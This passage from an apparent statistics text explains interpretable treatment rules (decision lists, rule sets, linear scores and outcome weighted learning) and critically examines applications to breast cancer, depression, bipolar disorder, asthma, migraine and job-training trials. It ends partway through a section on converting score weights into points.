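Each clause applies only to patients who met none of the earlier conditions. A patient with high scores on all four scales meets both conditions in the depression list but gets nefazodone, because the nefazodone clause comes first. If the order were reversed, the same patient would get psychotherapy.

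Zhang and colleagues restrict each condition to at most two characteristics, with one cutoff per characteristic. This leaves ten forms. A condition on one characteristic requires it to be either above its cutoff or not, which gives two forms. A condition on two characteristics joins two such requirements with "and" or "or", which gives the other eight. The limit keeps each clause easy to read. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, psychological studies have found that people quickly understand rules of this kind, at least when there are few conditions.

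### Building a list one clause at a time

The algorithm searches for the list with the highest estimated value, calculated from doubly robust scores. Analysts first choose possible cutoffs for each characteristic, from clinical guidelines or from percentiles of the data. With 50 characteristics and nine cutoffs each, the ten forms produce about 795,000 conditions. A computer can try all of these for a single clause, but there are more than 600 billion ways to choose conditions for two clauses. The algorithm is therefore greedy, so it finds the best clause, keeps it, and then looks for the best one to add.

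1. Estimate the value of giving everyone the same treatment, and keep the best treatment.
2. Try every list with one clause, using every condition and every choice of treatment for the patients who meet it and for those who do not. Keep the list with the highest value.
3. Compare its gain over the best single treatment with the standard error of that gain. If the gain is less than 1.645 standard errors, stop and give everyone the single treatment.
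4. Otherwise, write the list in two equivalent ways: "if *c*, then *a*; otherwise *b*" and "if not *c*, then *b*; otherwise *a*".
5. For each version, keep the existing clause and find the best one to add for the remaining patients. If the gain passes the same test, write the new clause both ways and repeat this step. If it fails, that list is finished.
6. Choose the finished list with the highest estimated value.

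The multiplier of 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The algorithm also stops when a list reaches a maximum length. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at ten clauses, but none of their lists reached it.

The paper's appendix works through an invented example with two patient characteristics. Giving everyone the best single treatment has a value of 10. The best clause, which divides patients at a cutoff on the first characteristic, raises the value to 15.

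| List | Value | Gain | Standard error | Gain needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause | 15 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Accept and write both ways |
| Original version plus a second clause | 16 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Reject |
| Negated version plus a second clause | 18 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | Accept and write both ways |
| First version of that list plus a third clause | 20 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | Reject |
| Second version of that list plus a third clause | 20.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | Reject |

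The algorithm returns a two-clause list with a value of 18. If it had not kept the negated version of the first clause, it would have returned the one-clause list, with a value of 15. Each patient gets the same treatment under either version of the first clause, but the two versions leave different patients for the second clause. The original version assigns treatment to patients at or below the cutoff, so a second clause can only divide those above it, which raises the value by 1. The negated version assigns treatment to patients above the cutoff, so a second clause can divide those at or below it, which raises the value by 3.

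The stopping test is too lenient because it treats each clause as if the analysts had chosen it in advance, when the algorithm picked it as the best of perhaps hundreds of thousands. Zhang and colleagues call their standard error a crude approximation for this reason, but found that it worked well enough in simulations. With 50 characteristics and a continuous outcome, the lists nearly always included the true effect modifiers and used 2% or less of the irrelevant characteristics. The lists did worse with yes-or-no outcomes. In one setting with three treatments and 1,500 patients, they used about 6% of the irrelevant characteristics, or roughly three, alongside the two that mattered. All the simulated settings had real effect modifiers, so the simulations do not show how often the algorithm would produce a list when no characteristic modified the treatment effect.

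In the same setting, the optimism was large enough that ordinary 95% intervals around the list's estimated value contained its true value only 33% of the time. Zhang and colleagues correct for this with a bootstrap. They give the trial's patients random weights, learn a new list from the reweighted data, and record how much higher that list's estimated value is on the reweighted data than on the original data. They average this difference over many repetitions to estimate the optimism, then subtract it from the original list's estimated value. With the correction, the intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

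### Measuring only what is needed

A clinician using a list can stop at the first condition that holds. In the depression list, a patient with high somatic anxiety and retardation scores gets nefazodone whatever the other two scores are, so nobody needs to measure them. Zhang and colleagues call this short-circuiting. They define a list's expected cost as

*N*₁*P*₁ + *N*₂*P*₂ + … + *N*_L*P*_L + *N*_L*P*₀

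where *P*_j is the share of patients whose treatment clause *j* decides, *P*₀ is the share who get the default, and *N*_j is the cost of measuring everything in the first *j* conditions. In the simplest version, every characteristic costs 1. Patients who meet the first condition of the depression list then cost 2 and all others cost 4, so if a quarter of patients met it, the expected cost would be 3.5.

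Two lists that always recommend the same treatments can have different costs. Suppose treatment depends on age and a blood marker, and 70% of patients are over 60.

| List | Expected cost | Marker tests per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| If over 60, A. Otherwise, if the marker is high, B. Otherwise, C. | 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3 | 30 |
| If 60 or under and the marker is high, B. Otherwise, if over 60, A. Otherwise, C. | 2 | 100 |

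The formula assumes that a clinic measures everything in a condition before checking it. A nurse using the second list could save the same 70 tests by asking about age first, but the first list makes that order explicit. The algorithm therefore looks for a list that needs less measurement, but never accepts a lower value to get one. It first finds the list with the highest value, then generates the other lists that give the trial's patients the same treatments and chooses the one whose measurements cost least. Generating and comparing these lists took under a second on average in the simulations.

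Splitting an "or" condition into two rules can also save measurements. "If *x* is low or *y* is low, A" gives the same recommendations as "if *x* is low, A; otherwise, if *y* is low, A", but the longer version shows that patients with a low *x* do not need a test for *y*.

In the simulations with 50 characteristics, the learned lists needed an average of 1.6 to 3.2 measurements per patient, compared with 21 to 36 for rules based on regression. The reduction in practice depends on how clinics collect the information. Retardation and sleep disturbance are both parts of the Hamilton depression scale, so a clinician who has one score probably already has the other.

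### The breast cancer and depression lists

Zhang and colleagues applied the algorithm to the NSABP trial behind the 1985 tamoxifen rule, using the 1,164 women with complete records. The outcome was surviving three years without disease. Gail and Simon had chosen age and PR level by clinical judgement. The algorithm could choose among age, PR level, ER level, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes, and it chose the same two. The resulting rule, given in Zhang's *List-based Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, assigns chemotherapy alone to women aged 51 or under with a PR level of 3 or less, and chemotherapy with tamoxifen to all others.

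The new list and the 1985 rule agree for 92% of the women, which is unsurprising given how similar they are. Both give tamoxifen to every woman over 51 and to every woman with a PR level above 10, who were 54% of the trial. The lower PR cutoff changes the recommendation only for younger women with levels between 3 and 10, and just 13% of women of all ages had levels in that range. The two rules also come from the same trial, so any chance pattern in its data could have influenced both.

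The algorithm had each woman's ER level but did not use it. The pooled tamoxifen trials later showed that ER status was what mattered. Choosing characteristics from the data instead of by judgement did not prevent this mistake, and may have made the rule look better supported, because the search had apparently confirmed the clinicians' choice.

For the depression list, the algorithm had 50 characteristics and used four. The trial enrolled 680 patients, of whom 647 had complete data, and the combination worked best on average. It was also more expensive and burdensome than either treatment alone, so Zhang and colleagues wanted a list that would reserve it for patients who benefited significantly from the addition. They offer a clinical explanation for each clause:

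- Patients with strong physical anxiety and significant cognitive impairment, which is how they interpret the retardation score, may be unlikely to benefit from psychotherapy, so they get nefazodone alone.
- Psychotherapy is a primary treatment for anxiety, and nefazodone is associated with disturbed sleep, so patients with considerable anxiety and severe sleep problems may do best with psychotherapy alone.

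These explanations are plausible, but a clinician could question both. Anxiety counts against psychotherapy in the first clause and in favour of it in the second. The data also included a separate score for cognitive disturbance, which the algorithm did not choose. More importantly, the search maximised only the improvement in symptoms and ignored the burden of treatment, so it would choose nefazodone alone only if those patients were estimated to have fewer symptoms without psychotherapy than with it. If psychotherapy merely failed to help them, adding it would make no difference, so this does not explain why they were estimated to do worse with it.

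Nefazodone later proved to cause rare cases of liver failure, and its original maker stopped selling it in the United States in 2004. The depression list, like the tamoxifen rule, is therefore a historical example.

### When the greedy search stops too early

A greedy search misses clauses that are useful only in combination. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a single characteristic *x*, spread evenly between −2 and 2. The average outcome is *x*(*x* − 1) on treatment A and −*x*(*x* − 1) on treatment B, so A is better when *x* is below 0 or above 1, and B is better in between.

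| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| A for everyone | 1.33 |
| If *x* is 0 or less, A. Otherwise, B. | 1.00 |
| If *x* is 0 or less, A. Otherwise, if *x* is 1 or less, B. Otherwise, A. | 1.42 |

The best decision list has two clauses, but no single clause improves on giving everyone treatment A, so the 2015 algorithm stops before it tests a second clause.

The revised algorithm begins with a black-box model that predicts each patient's outcome on each treatment. When it evaluates a possible first clause, it assumes that patients the clause does not cover will get whatever the black-box model recommends, instead of one fixed treatment. In the example, "if *x* is 0 or less, A" then loses nothing, so the algorithm can choose it and go on to divide the remaining patients. It also gives a small bonus to clauses that cover more patients or use fewer characteristics.

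This makes the list a surrogate rule, which inherits the black-box model's mistakes. The 2016 algorithm uses only that model's predictions, so it lacks the protection that doubly robust scores provide when the outcome model is wrong. *Explainable AI enables clinical trial patient selection to retrospectively improve treatment effects* applies a similar approach to a schizophrenia trial. It uses regression to label each patient as suited to the treatment or not, then learns a decision list that predicts the labels.

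### Lists for a sequence of decisions

The 2016 algorithm can also learn a separate list for each of several decisions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with part of STEP-BD, an American study of bipolar disorder that tested whether adding an antidepressant to a mood stabiliser helps depressed patients. Half of the patients were randomly assigned to placebo, a quarter to bupropion and a quarter to paroxetine. After six weeks, patients who had responded continued as before, and those who had not responded to an antidepressant were offered a higher dose. Patients who had not responded to placebo were randomly assigned again, this time to one of the two antidepressants. The outcome was a depression score at week 12.

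The algorithm works backwards because the best first treatment depends on what will follow it. It first learns the list for week 6. It then predicts how each patient would do by week 12 if that list determined their second treatment, and uses these predictions as the outcome when it learns the list for week 0.

| Decision | List |
|---|---|
| Week 0 | If the depression score is above 8.625, bupropion. Otherwise, if it is 4.875 or less and the patient is not white, paroxetine. Otherwise, placebo. |
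| Week 6 | If the mood elevation score is 0.875 or less, bupropion. Otherwise, if the depression score is above 8.5, bupropion. Otherwise, paroxetine. |

The choice at week 6 applies only to patients who did not respond to placebo, because only they were randomised again. Both of its conditions lead to bupropion, so joining them with "or" would give the same recommendations. Keeping them separate means that patients with a low mood elevation score do not need the other score. The cutoffs have up to three decimal places because the algorithm tries every value that occurs in the data, and a clinic would probably round them.

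Antidepressants made little difference on average in this trial, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing patients by depression score might improve the average outcome. They give no reason why race should matter. The condition on race could reflect a chance finding, or race could stand in for something else, as PR level did for ER status. Anyone who reads the list can see this condition and ask for evidence before using the list, whereas the condition would be much harder to notice in a black-box model.

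### Charging for tests and treatments

The 2015 algorithm considers the cost of measurements only when it chooses between lists that give the same recommendations. Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Regimes for Treatment Recommendation*, include costs in the quantity that their search maximises:

λ₁ × average outcome − λ₂ × average cost of tests − λ₃ × average cost of treatments

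The method can therefore accept a slightly worse average outcome if it saves enough on tests or drugs. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which someone has to choose, determine how much is enough. Finding the best list is computationally intractable for large problems, so the method builds many lists clause by clause, concentrating on promising beginnings and discarding unpromising ones.

Lakkaraju and Rudin applied it to the records of 60,048 asthma patients, who had received either quick-relief drugs, with a cost of 10, or long-term controller drugs, with a cost of 15. Symptoms, medical history and personal details cost 1 each. A peak flow test, which measures how fast someone can breathe out, cost 2. Spirometry, a fuller breathing test, cost 4. A methacholine test, in which the patient inhales a substance that can narrow the airways, cost 6. The method produced this list:

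| Order | Condition | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive spirometry, previous asthma and a severe cough | Controller |
| 2 | Positive spirometry and no previous asthma | Quick relief |
| 3 | Short of breath, female, over 40 and previous asthma | Controller |
| 4 | Positive peak flow test, wheezing and no previous respiratory problem | Quick relief |
| 5 | Chest pain, previous respiratory problem and positive methacholine test | Controller |
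| Default | Everyone else | Quick relief |

The methacholine test comes last, and only 8.23% of patients need it. The average cost of assessing a patient was 13.87, compared with 18.58 for a list from the 2015 algorithm and 25 for a method that used all 16 characteristics.

The list could be cheaper still. The fourth clause never changes a recommendation. Patients who meet its condition have had no previous respiratory problem, and the fifth clause applies only to patients who have had one, so without the fourth clause they would get quick relief by default. The fourth clause may be there because the cost formula includes every test in a condition, so deciding these patients' treatment earlier avoids a notional charge for methacholine. A doctor could avoid both the methacholine test and the test in the fourth clause for these patients by asking about previous respiratory problems.

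These were ordinary medical records, not a randomised trial, and doctors tend to prescribe controller drugs for worse asthma, so the comparison may be confounded. *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes* (Lakkaraju and Rudin, 2017) also applies the method to judges' bail decisions, which raise the same problem.

### Order, and rules that do without it

The asthma list also shows the risk of reading one clause in isolation. The second clause recommends quick relief, which is also the default, so it matters only for patients who would otherwise meet the fifth condition and get a controller drug. A doctor who remembered only the fifth clause would give some of these patients the wrong drug, and someone updating the list could delete the second clause because it looks redundant.

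Order also makes long lists harder to learn. If the algorithm gets the first cutoff slightly wrong, it learns every later clause from a slightly wrong group of patients. In the theory Zhang and colleagues developed in 2016, the chance of a wrong recommendation is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as the number of patients raised to a negative exponent. Each clause multiplies that exponent by two thirds, so after three clauses it is less than a third of its original size. This reduction disappears if every characteristic can take only a limited number of values, such as yes or no.

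The 2015 algorithm can need a lot of data to recover the right list. In simulations of a difficult setting, with three treatments, a yes-or-no outcome and 50 characteristics to choose from, it found a list with the correct form and characteristics only 70% of the time, even with 10,000 patients. The lists still recommended the best treatment for 94% of patients, so a list can perform well even if its clauses are a poor guide to which characteristics matter.

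*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) avoids the problem of order by using rule sets. A rule set recommends treatment to anyone who meets at least one of several rules, as in "treat if (A and B) or C". All the rules lead to the same treatment, so their order does not matter and each can be read separately. A patient who meets one rule needs no further checks, but ruling out treatment requires checking every rule. A rule set can only choose between treating and not treating, so it could not express the depression list.

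Chiu's method starts with an estimate of each person's treatment effect and looks for a rule set that maximises

(share of people covered)^α × (their average effect, rescaled)

If α is zero, group size does not matter, and the search favours the few people with the largest estimated effects. A larger α favours larger groups. Repeating the search with different values of α produces several rule sets, from those that select small groups with large effects to those that select large groups with smaller effects. This is useful when the supply of a treatment is limited or uncertain.

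Chiu tested the method on 7,830 participants in a randomised study of Job Corps, an American training programme for young people, with weekly earnings after three years as the outcome. The rule sets did about as well on the 30% of participants kept for testing as on the other 70%, and Chiu concludes that there was little overfitting. But the test was not fully independent, because the model that estimated individual effects had used everyone's outcomes before the split. Chiu also acknowledges that small changes in the data can produce different rules, a general problem with rule-based methods.

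### The default clause

The default has no condition of its own, so it is easy to overlook, although it may apply to most patients. When Zhang and colleagues explain the first bipolar list, they describe who should get bupropion and who should get paroxetine but do not mention who gets placebo. Placebo goes to everyone with a depression score above 4.875 and up to 8.625, and to white patients with lower scores. In the depression list, few readers would work out from the words "everyone else" that patients get the combination if at least one of the first two scores is at or below its cutoff and at least one of the other two is as well.

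The evidence for the default treatment can also be weaker than it looks. The 2015 algorithm stops adding clauses when no further clause passes its test, which may happen only because the trial was too small. The remaining patients get the treatment with the best average result for them as a group, but some of them might do better on another.

The default in a decision list can escape scrutiny, as in the 1985 tamoxifen rule. The rule's only condition withholds tamoxifen from women aged 50 or under with low PR levels, which naturally draws attention to that group. The default gives the drug to every woman over 50, including those with ER-poor tumours, for whom the pooled trials found no apparent benefit. The list that Zhang and colleagues learned from the same trial likewise gives tamoxifen to every woman over 51.

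## Linear scores

A linear score compares a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics with a cutoff. The policy is to treat if

*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*_k*x*_k > *c*

where each *x* is a characteristic, each *β* is its weight and *c* is the cutoff. Zhang, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Method for Estimating Optimal Treatment Regimes*, learned a linear score from the NSABP trial behind the 1985 tamoxifen rule. It gives a woman chemotherapy alone if

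age + 7.98 × log(1 + PR) ≤ 60

and otherwise adds tamoxifen. The logarithm is the natural one. A 47-year-old with a PR level of 6 has a total of 47 + 15.5 = 62.5, so she gets tamoxifen, which the 1985 rule would have withheld.

### A straight boundary

On a chart of age against log(1 + PR), women whose totals are exactly 60 lie on a straight line. The line runs from age 60 at a PR level of 0, through age 41 at a level of 10, to age 23 at 100. Women on or below it get chemotherapy alone. With three characteristics the boundary is a plane, and the same algebra works for any number of characteristics.

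The boundary is straight only in the quantities the score adds up. If the chart showed PR itself, the line would curve because of the logarithm. Analysts can use any transformation they fix in advance, including squares and products. A squared term lets a score pick out patients in the middle of a range, which a weighted sum of the raw values cannot do.

Because the line slopes, one characteristic can make up for another. Each doubling of 1 + PR adds 5.5 to a woman's total, the same as being 5.5 years older. Decision lists with one cutoff per characteristic can only approximate the slope in steps, using several clauses. When several effect modifiers each add modestly to a treatment's benefit, a score needs only one weight for each.

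The same flexibility is a problem when one variable cannot biologically compensate for another. Tamoxifen requires the oestrogen receptor (ER) to work, and older age cannot make up for its absence, yet the NSABP score assigns tamoxifen to every woman over 60. Analysts could add ER status with a weight so large that the other variables could not outweigh it, but the rule would then be an if-then statement followed by a score, and it would be clearer written that way.

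It is also hard for a clinician to check how a linear score trades one variable against another. An oncologist may have a view on whether a PR level of 10 is a sensible cutoff, but few would have a view on whether a doubling of PR should count as much as five years of age or eight.

### What a weight means

A weight describes how strongly a characteristic pushes the recommendation towards treatment. It does not describe the patient's risk. Suppose that patients' symptoms in some trial improve, on average, by

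20 − 3 × severity + drug × (6 − 0.1 × age)

where *drug* is 1 for patients who take it and 0 for the others. Severity is a strong prognostic factor, but it has no effect on what the drug adds. The drug adds 6 − 0.1 × age, which is positive below the age of 60, so the best policy is to treat everyone under 60. Severity has a weight of zero in that policy, although a doctor predicting how patients will do would look at it first.

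The overall size of the weights in a linear score is arbitrary, because multiplying all of them and the cutoff by ten changes no recommendation. Each weight also depends on the units of its characteristic, so measuring age in months instead of years divides its weight by 12. Readers can compare weights only after analysts have put the characteristics on a common scale, usually by dividing each one by its standard deviation.

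Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, warn that the total score does not translate into a probability as it would in a logistic regression. In their interpretation, a positive weight means that the policy treats a larger share of patients with high values of the characteristic than of patients with low values. This holds only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If age had a positive weight but older patients tended to have low values of another positively weighted characteristic, the two effects could cancel out, and the policy might not treat a larger share of older patients.

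Whether a higher total means a larger benefit depends on how analysts learned the score. In a regression, the total estimates the treatment effect, so a higher total means a larger estimated benefit. Methods that search for the best policy are designed only to put patients on the right side of the cutoff, so a woman with a total of 80 under the NSABP score does not necessarily gain more from tamoxifen than a woman with a total of 61.

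### Regression with treatment interactions

The most familiar way to learn a linear score is to fit a regression like the formula above, in which treatment interacts with patient characteristics. The score is the part that multiplies the treatment. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, a review of methods, describes Qian and Murphy's version, which starts with every characteristic and interaction. This version then drops weak terms using the LASSO, a penalty that shrinks their coefficients to zero.

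The review adds that this approach may miss the best policy when the regression has the wrong form. For example, a hypothetical drug seriously harms patients with the worst kidney function and slightly helps everyone else. The example divides patients into five equal groups and gives effects as extra recoveries per 100 patients.

| Kidney function | True effect | Effect according to the best-fitting straight line |
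|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | −10 | −5.2 |
| 2 | +2 | −2.8 |
| 3 | +2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +2 | +2.0 |
| 5 (best) | +2 | +4.4 |

The large harm in the first group distorts the regression's estimates for the other groups, so the resulting policy treats only groups 4 and 5. This policy gains 0.8 recoveries per 100 patients overall, whereas treating groups 2 to 5 would gain 1.6. Both policies compare kidney function with a single cutoff, so the form of the score does not cause this shortfall. A larger trial would not help, because the regression would only estimate the same wrong line more precisely.

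### Searching for the weights directly

Zhang, Tsiatis and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the score whose policy has the highest doubly robust estimate of value. In the kidney example, this search would return the second policy if the trial were large enough.

The best weights are hard to find because the estimated value changes in jumps. A small change to a weight has no effect until the boundary passes a patient and flips that patient's recommendation. Most optimisation methods follow the slope of the function they are maximising, but here the slope is zero between jumps. Analysts have instead tried weights on a grid, or used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best candidates so far. Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider both methods impractical when there are many characteristics. A grid with 20 values for each of ten weights already has about 10 trillion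 combinations.

The jumps also mean that a trial cannot determine the weights exactly. Unless some woman's total is exactly 60, a small enough change to the 7.98 in the NSABP score alters no recommendation in the trial. The estimated value then stays the same, so the second decimal place of the weight is not meaningful.

### Empirical welfare maximisation

Economists face the same problem when they decide who should be eligible for a public programme. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call their solution empirical welfare maximisation, a direct search that uses the weighting estimate of value. A linear score in this setting is an "eligibility score". For many practical problems, optimisation software can now find the exact maximum, whereas a grid search or a genetic algorithm finds only a good candidate.

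Kitagawa and Tetenov tried this on the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, which randomly offered two thirds of its applicants a mix of training and help with finding work. The analysis covered 11,204 adults and their earnings over the next 30 months. The rules could use only years of education and earnings in the previous year. Kitagawa and Tetenov left out race, gender and age because policymakers usually cannot base eligibility on them.

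Their 2017 working paper reports the estimated gain per person compared with offering the programme to nobody. The services cost an average of $774 for each person assigned to them, and the last two columns show the gain after subtracting this cost.

| Rule | Share offered the programme | Gain | Share, allowing for cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $385 |
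| One cutoff for each characteristic | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Linear score, direct search | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Linear score, regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| Flexible regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

The two linear scores have the same form and come from the same data, but the regression gives previous earnings a positive weight and the direct search gives them a negative one. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that the two methods would converge on the same rule in a large enough sample if the regression had the right form, so a wrong form could explain the difference. Chance could also explain it, since both rules treat at least 90% of people and differ on only a few. Either way, the sign of a weight is weak evidence about who benefits more.

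The gains in the table are also uncertain. After costs, the 95% confidence interval for the directly searched score runs from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532. Kitagawa and Tetenov estimated each rule's gain on the same people whose data they used to choose it, so the estimates may be too high. This may account for part of the advantage over offering the programme to everyone, and may help explain why the flexible regression has the largest estimated gain. Kitagawa and Tetenov doubt that a public programme could use the regression's rule, because the eligible groups form scattered patches on the chart.

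They also found that adding a constant to everyone's outcome can change the rule the basic method chooses. Suppose analysts recorded recovery as 101 and non-recovery as 100. Each patient whose treatment matched the policy would then contribute about the same large amount, and the estimate would mostly reflect how many patients matched. This evens out in a very large trial, but in a real one it adds noise and lets researchers change the rule by recoding the outcome. Subtracting the average outcome first solves the problem, and Kitagawa and Tetenov did this for the job-training results.

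### Outcome weighted learning

An exact search becomes too slow when the score has many characteristics. Outcome weighted learning instead turns the search into a classification problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

*Contrast weighted learning for robust optimal treatment rule estimation* gives the derivation. In the weighting estimate of a policy's value, each matching patient contributes their outcome divided by their chance of the assignment they got. The sum of this quantity over all patients, matching or not, is the same for every policy. The policy with the largest sum over matching patients is therefore the one with the smallest sum over the patients who do not match. So analysts can minimise

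(1 / *n*) × the sum, over patients who do not match, of (outcome / chance of the assignment received)

A classification algorithm learns to predict a label with few mistakes. Here the label is the treatment each patient got, and the quantity in brackets is the penalty for a mistake. The penalty for predicting a different treatment is larger for patients who did well than for those who did badly.

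The two calculations agree in the invented trial of younger and older patients. Each of the 115 patients who recovered has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and everyone else has a weight of 0, so the weights total 230. If the policy is to treat only the younger patients, 45 of those who recovered received a different treatment from the one it would give them (25 younger patients on control and 20 older ones on the drug). Their weights total 90, which leaves 140 out of 200, or 70%, as before. Treating everyone conflicts with the treatment of the 55 who recovered on control, whose weights total 110, which leaves 120 out of 200, or 60%.

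An outcome below zero would give a patient a negative weight, which these algorithms cannot use. Bian, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative Learning of Individualized Treatment Rules from Multiple Studies*, handle this by first subtracting from the outcome a prediction based on the patient's characteristics. Suppose a patient on a drug improves by 3 points when similar patients average 8. The difference is −5, so the patient counts with a weight of 5 as an example of someone who should have had the other treatment. With a suitable prediction, minimising the weighted mistakes is equivalent to maximising the doubly robust estimate of value.

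The number of mistakes still changes in steps as the weights change, and Bian and colleagues note that minimising it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. They and others therefore replace this count, known as the 0-1 loss, with a loss that changes gradually. The new loss depends on *u*, the distance between the patient's total and the cutoff. *u* is positive if the score agrees with the label and negative if it does not.

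| Loss | *u* = 2 | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = −0.5 | *u* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Huberised hinge | 0 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Smoothed ramp | 0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |

The two hinge losses are convex, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss will reach its minimum. The hinge has a corner at *u* = 1, which the Huberised version smooths out. Both keep rising for patients far on the wrong side, so a few unusual patients can tilt the whole boundary. The smoothed ramp levels off at 2, but it is not convex. Zhang, Yang and colleagues minimised it by solving a series of convex problems, and found in simulations that it performed much like the hinge.

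Minimising hinge loss does not always find the linear score with the highest value, because the loss also depends on the size of each mistake. For this reason, Kitagawa and Tetenov object to using such losses when the policy has to come from a restricted class. Clinical researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Allocation to Telehealth and In-Person Prolonged Exposure for Women Veterans* used it to choose between remote and in-person therapy for women traumatised by sexual assault or harassment during military service. The analysts penalised large weights and compared the learned rule with giving everyone the same format.

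### Choosing which characteristics to keep

A score with 40 weights is still linear, but nobody could take it in at a glance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues shorten scores with the adaptive LASSO. The ordinary LASSO adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant *λ* times the sum of the sizes of the weights, so a characteristic stays in the score only if it reduces the loss by enough to pay for its weight. The adaptive version first estimates the weights without a penalty, then charges each characteristic at a different rate:

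*λ* × the sum of (size of new weight / size of initial weight)

The penalty per unit of new weight is 0.5*λ* for a characteristic with an initial weight of 2 and 10*λ* for one with an initial weight of 0.1. Strong characteristics therefore keep most of their weight, and weak ones tend to drop out. Analysts have to standardise the characteristics first, or the penalty would depend on whether they measured age in months or years.

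Analysts choose *λ* by cross-validation. They can take the *λ* with the highest cross-validated value or, for a shorter score, the largest *λ* whose value is within one standard error of the highest. They then drop any characteristic whose weight is small compared with the largest weight, and refit the remaining weights without a penalty.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 patients each. Two of the patients' 20 characteristics determined the best treatment. The short scores did better than a causal forest, which averages many trees to estimate treatment effects. They did about as well as R-learning, which also estimates the effects first, although the abstract says they beat both methods. The share of patients who got the right recommendation varied more across datasets with the short scores than with R-learning, perhaps because the short-score method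 sometimes dropped a characteristic that mattered.

These were favourable conditions. Few trials have 3,000 patients, and the simulated characteristics were independent of one another. Real characteristics are correlated, as the two hormone receptors are in breast cancer. When two characteristics carry similar information, a penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

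The paper's application shows how a short score can look better than the evidence supports. It uses an observational study of 2,190 people with migraine who took either the antibody galcanezumab or another treatment to prevent attacks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ranked the patients' characteristics by their weights and added them to the score one at a time.

| Characteristics in the score | Estimated value | 95% confidence interval |
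|---|---|---|
| None (galcanezumab for everyone) | 0.47 | |
| 1 | 0.65 | −1.12 to 2.42 |
| 7 | 2.11 | 0.50 to 3.73 |
| 15 | 3.03 | 1.52 to 4.54 |

They recommend stopping where the curve flattens, at 11 or 15 characteristics, and describe the score with seven as significantly better than giving everyone galcanezumab. For that claim, they compare the interval's lower end, 0.50, with 0.47, ignoring the uncertainty in 0.47. They also estimated the values on the same patients they used to fit the weights, so part of the curve's rise may be due to overfitting.

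The ranking is at least short enough for a doctor to read and question. Acid reflux comes first, ahead of age and nausea. Being Black comes fifth and being male sixth, although Zhang, Yang and colleagues had excluded ethnicity on ethical grounds.

### Learning from two trials at once

Single trials are usually too small to find effect modifiers reliably, so Bian and colleagues combine trials that have only one treatment in common. EMBARC compared the antidepressant sertraline with placebo in 203 patients with major depression, and iSPOT-D compared it with another antidepressant, venlafaxine, in 337. The method fits a separate linear score to each trial and adds a penalty for every patient on whom the two scores disagree about giving sertraline.

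The simpler of the method's two versions adjusts each patient's outcome before learning the score. It adds a small bonus if the patient got the treatment that the other trial's score favours, and otherwise subtracts the same amount. Cross-validation sets the size of the bonus, which should shrink towards zero if the other trial doesn't help. The fuller version also uses data from the other trial's individual patients.

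The penalty assumes that a patient who does better on sertraline than on placebo will probably also do better on it than on venlafaxine. But for some patients both drugs may work, and venlafaxine may work better. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that the method is most useful when the shared treatment is either the best or the worst of the three.

In simulations, borrowing usually reduced the error in a policy's estimated value, but the reduction shrank as the trials became less alike. When the trials differed a lot and had only 100 patients each, borrowing made the first trial's results slightly worse, because cross-validation did not reliably switch it off. Adding patients from the same trial helped more than borrowing, as a score learned from 200 patients in one trial did better than one that combined 100 from each of two trials.

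For the real trials, Bian and colleagues learned scores from a random half of the patients, tested them on the other half and repeated this 100 times. The scores used age, sex, education, two measures of depression and ten measures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The outcome was the improvement in points on the Hamilton depression scale.

| Policy | EMBARC | iSPOT-D |
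|---|---|---|
| Sertraline for everyone | 7.670 | 12.414 |
| Score without EEG, one trial | 7.399 | 12.329 |
| Score with EEG, one trial | 7.726 | 12.486 |
| Score with EEG, both trials | 7.733 | 12.515 |

The best scores did better than giving everyone sertraline by 0.06 points in one trial and 0.10 in the other. The estimates had standard deviations of about 0.8 and 0.5 across repetitions. Some of that variation would affect every policy alike, but Bian and colleagues give no interval for the difference. Without the EEG, the scores did worse than giving everyone sertraline, so a clinic would have to record an EEG from every patient to gain at most 0.1 points.

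Even that gain may be an overestimate. Bian and colleagues picked the ten EEG measures by testing which ones interacted with treatment, and they describe this step before the split into halves. If they used all the patients to pick the measures, the test halves had already influenced the scores. Linear scores did better in these trials than scores with curved boundaries, which favours simplicity.

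### From weights to points

Few clinicians will multiply a logarithm by 7.98 during a consultation. Analysts therefore often convert weights into whole-number points, as in the DAPT score, which doctors use to decide how long patients should take two anti-clotting drugs after a coronary stent. The usual conversion has four steps:

1. Cut each continuous characteristic into bands, and let one typical value stand for everyone in a band.
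2. Decide how much of the original total one point represents.
3. Divide each contribution by that amount and round to the nearest whole number.
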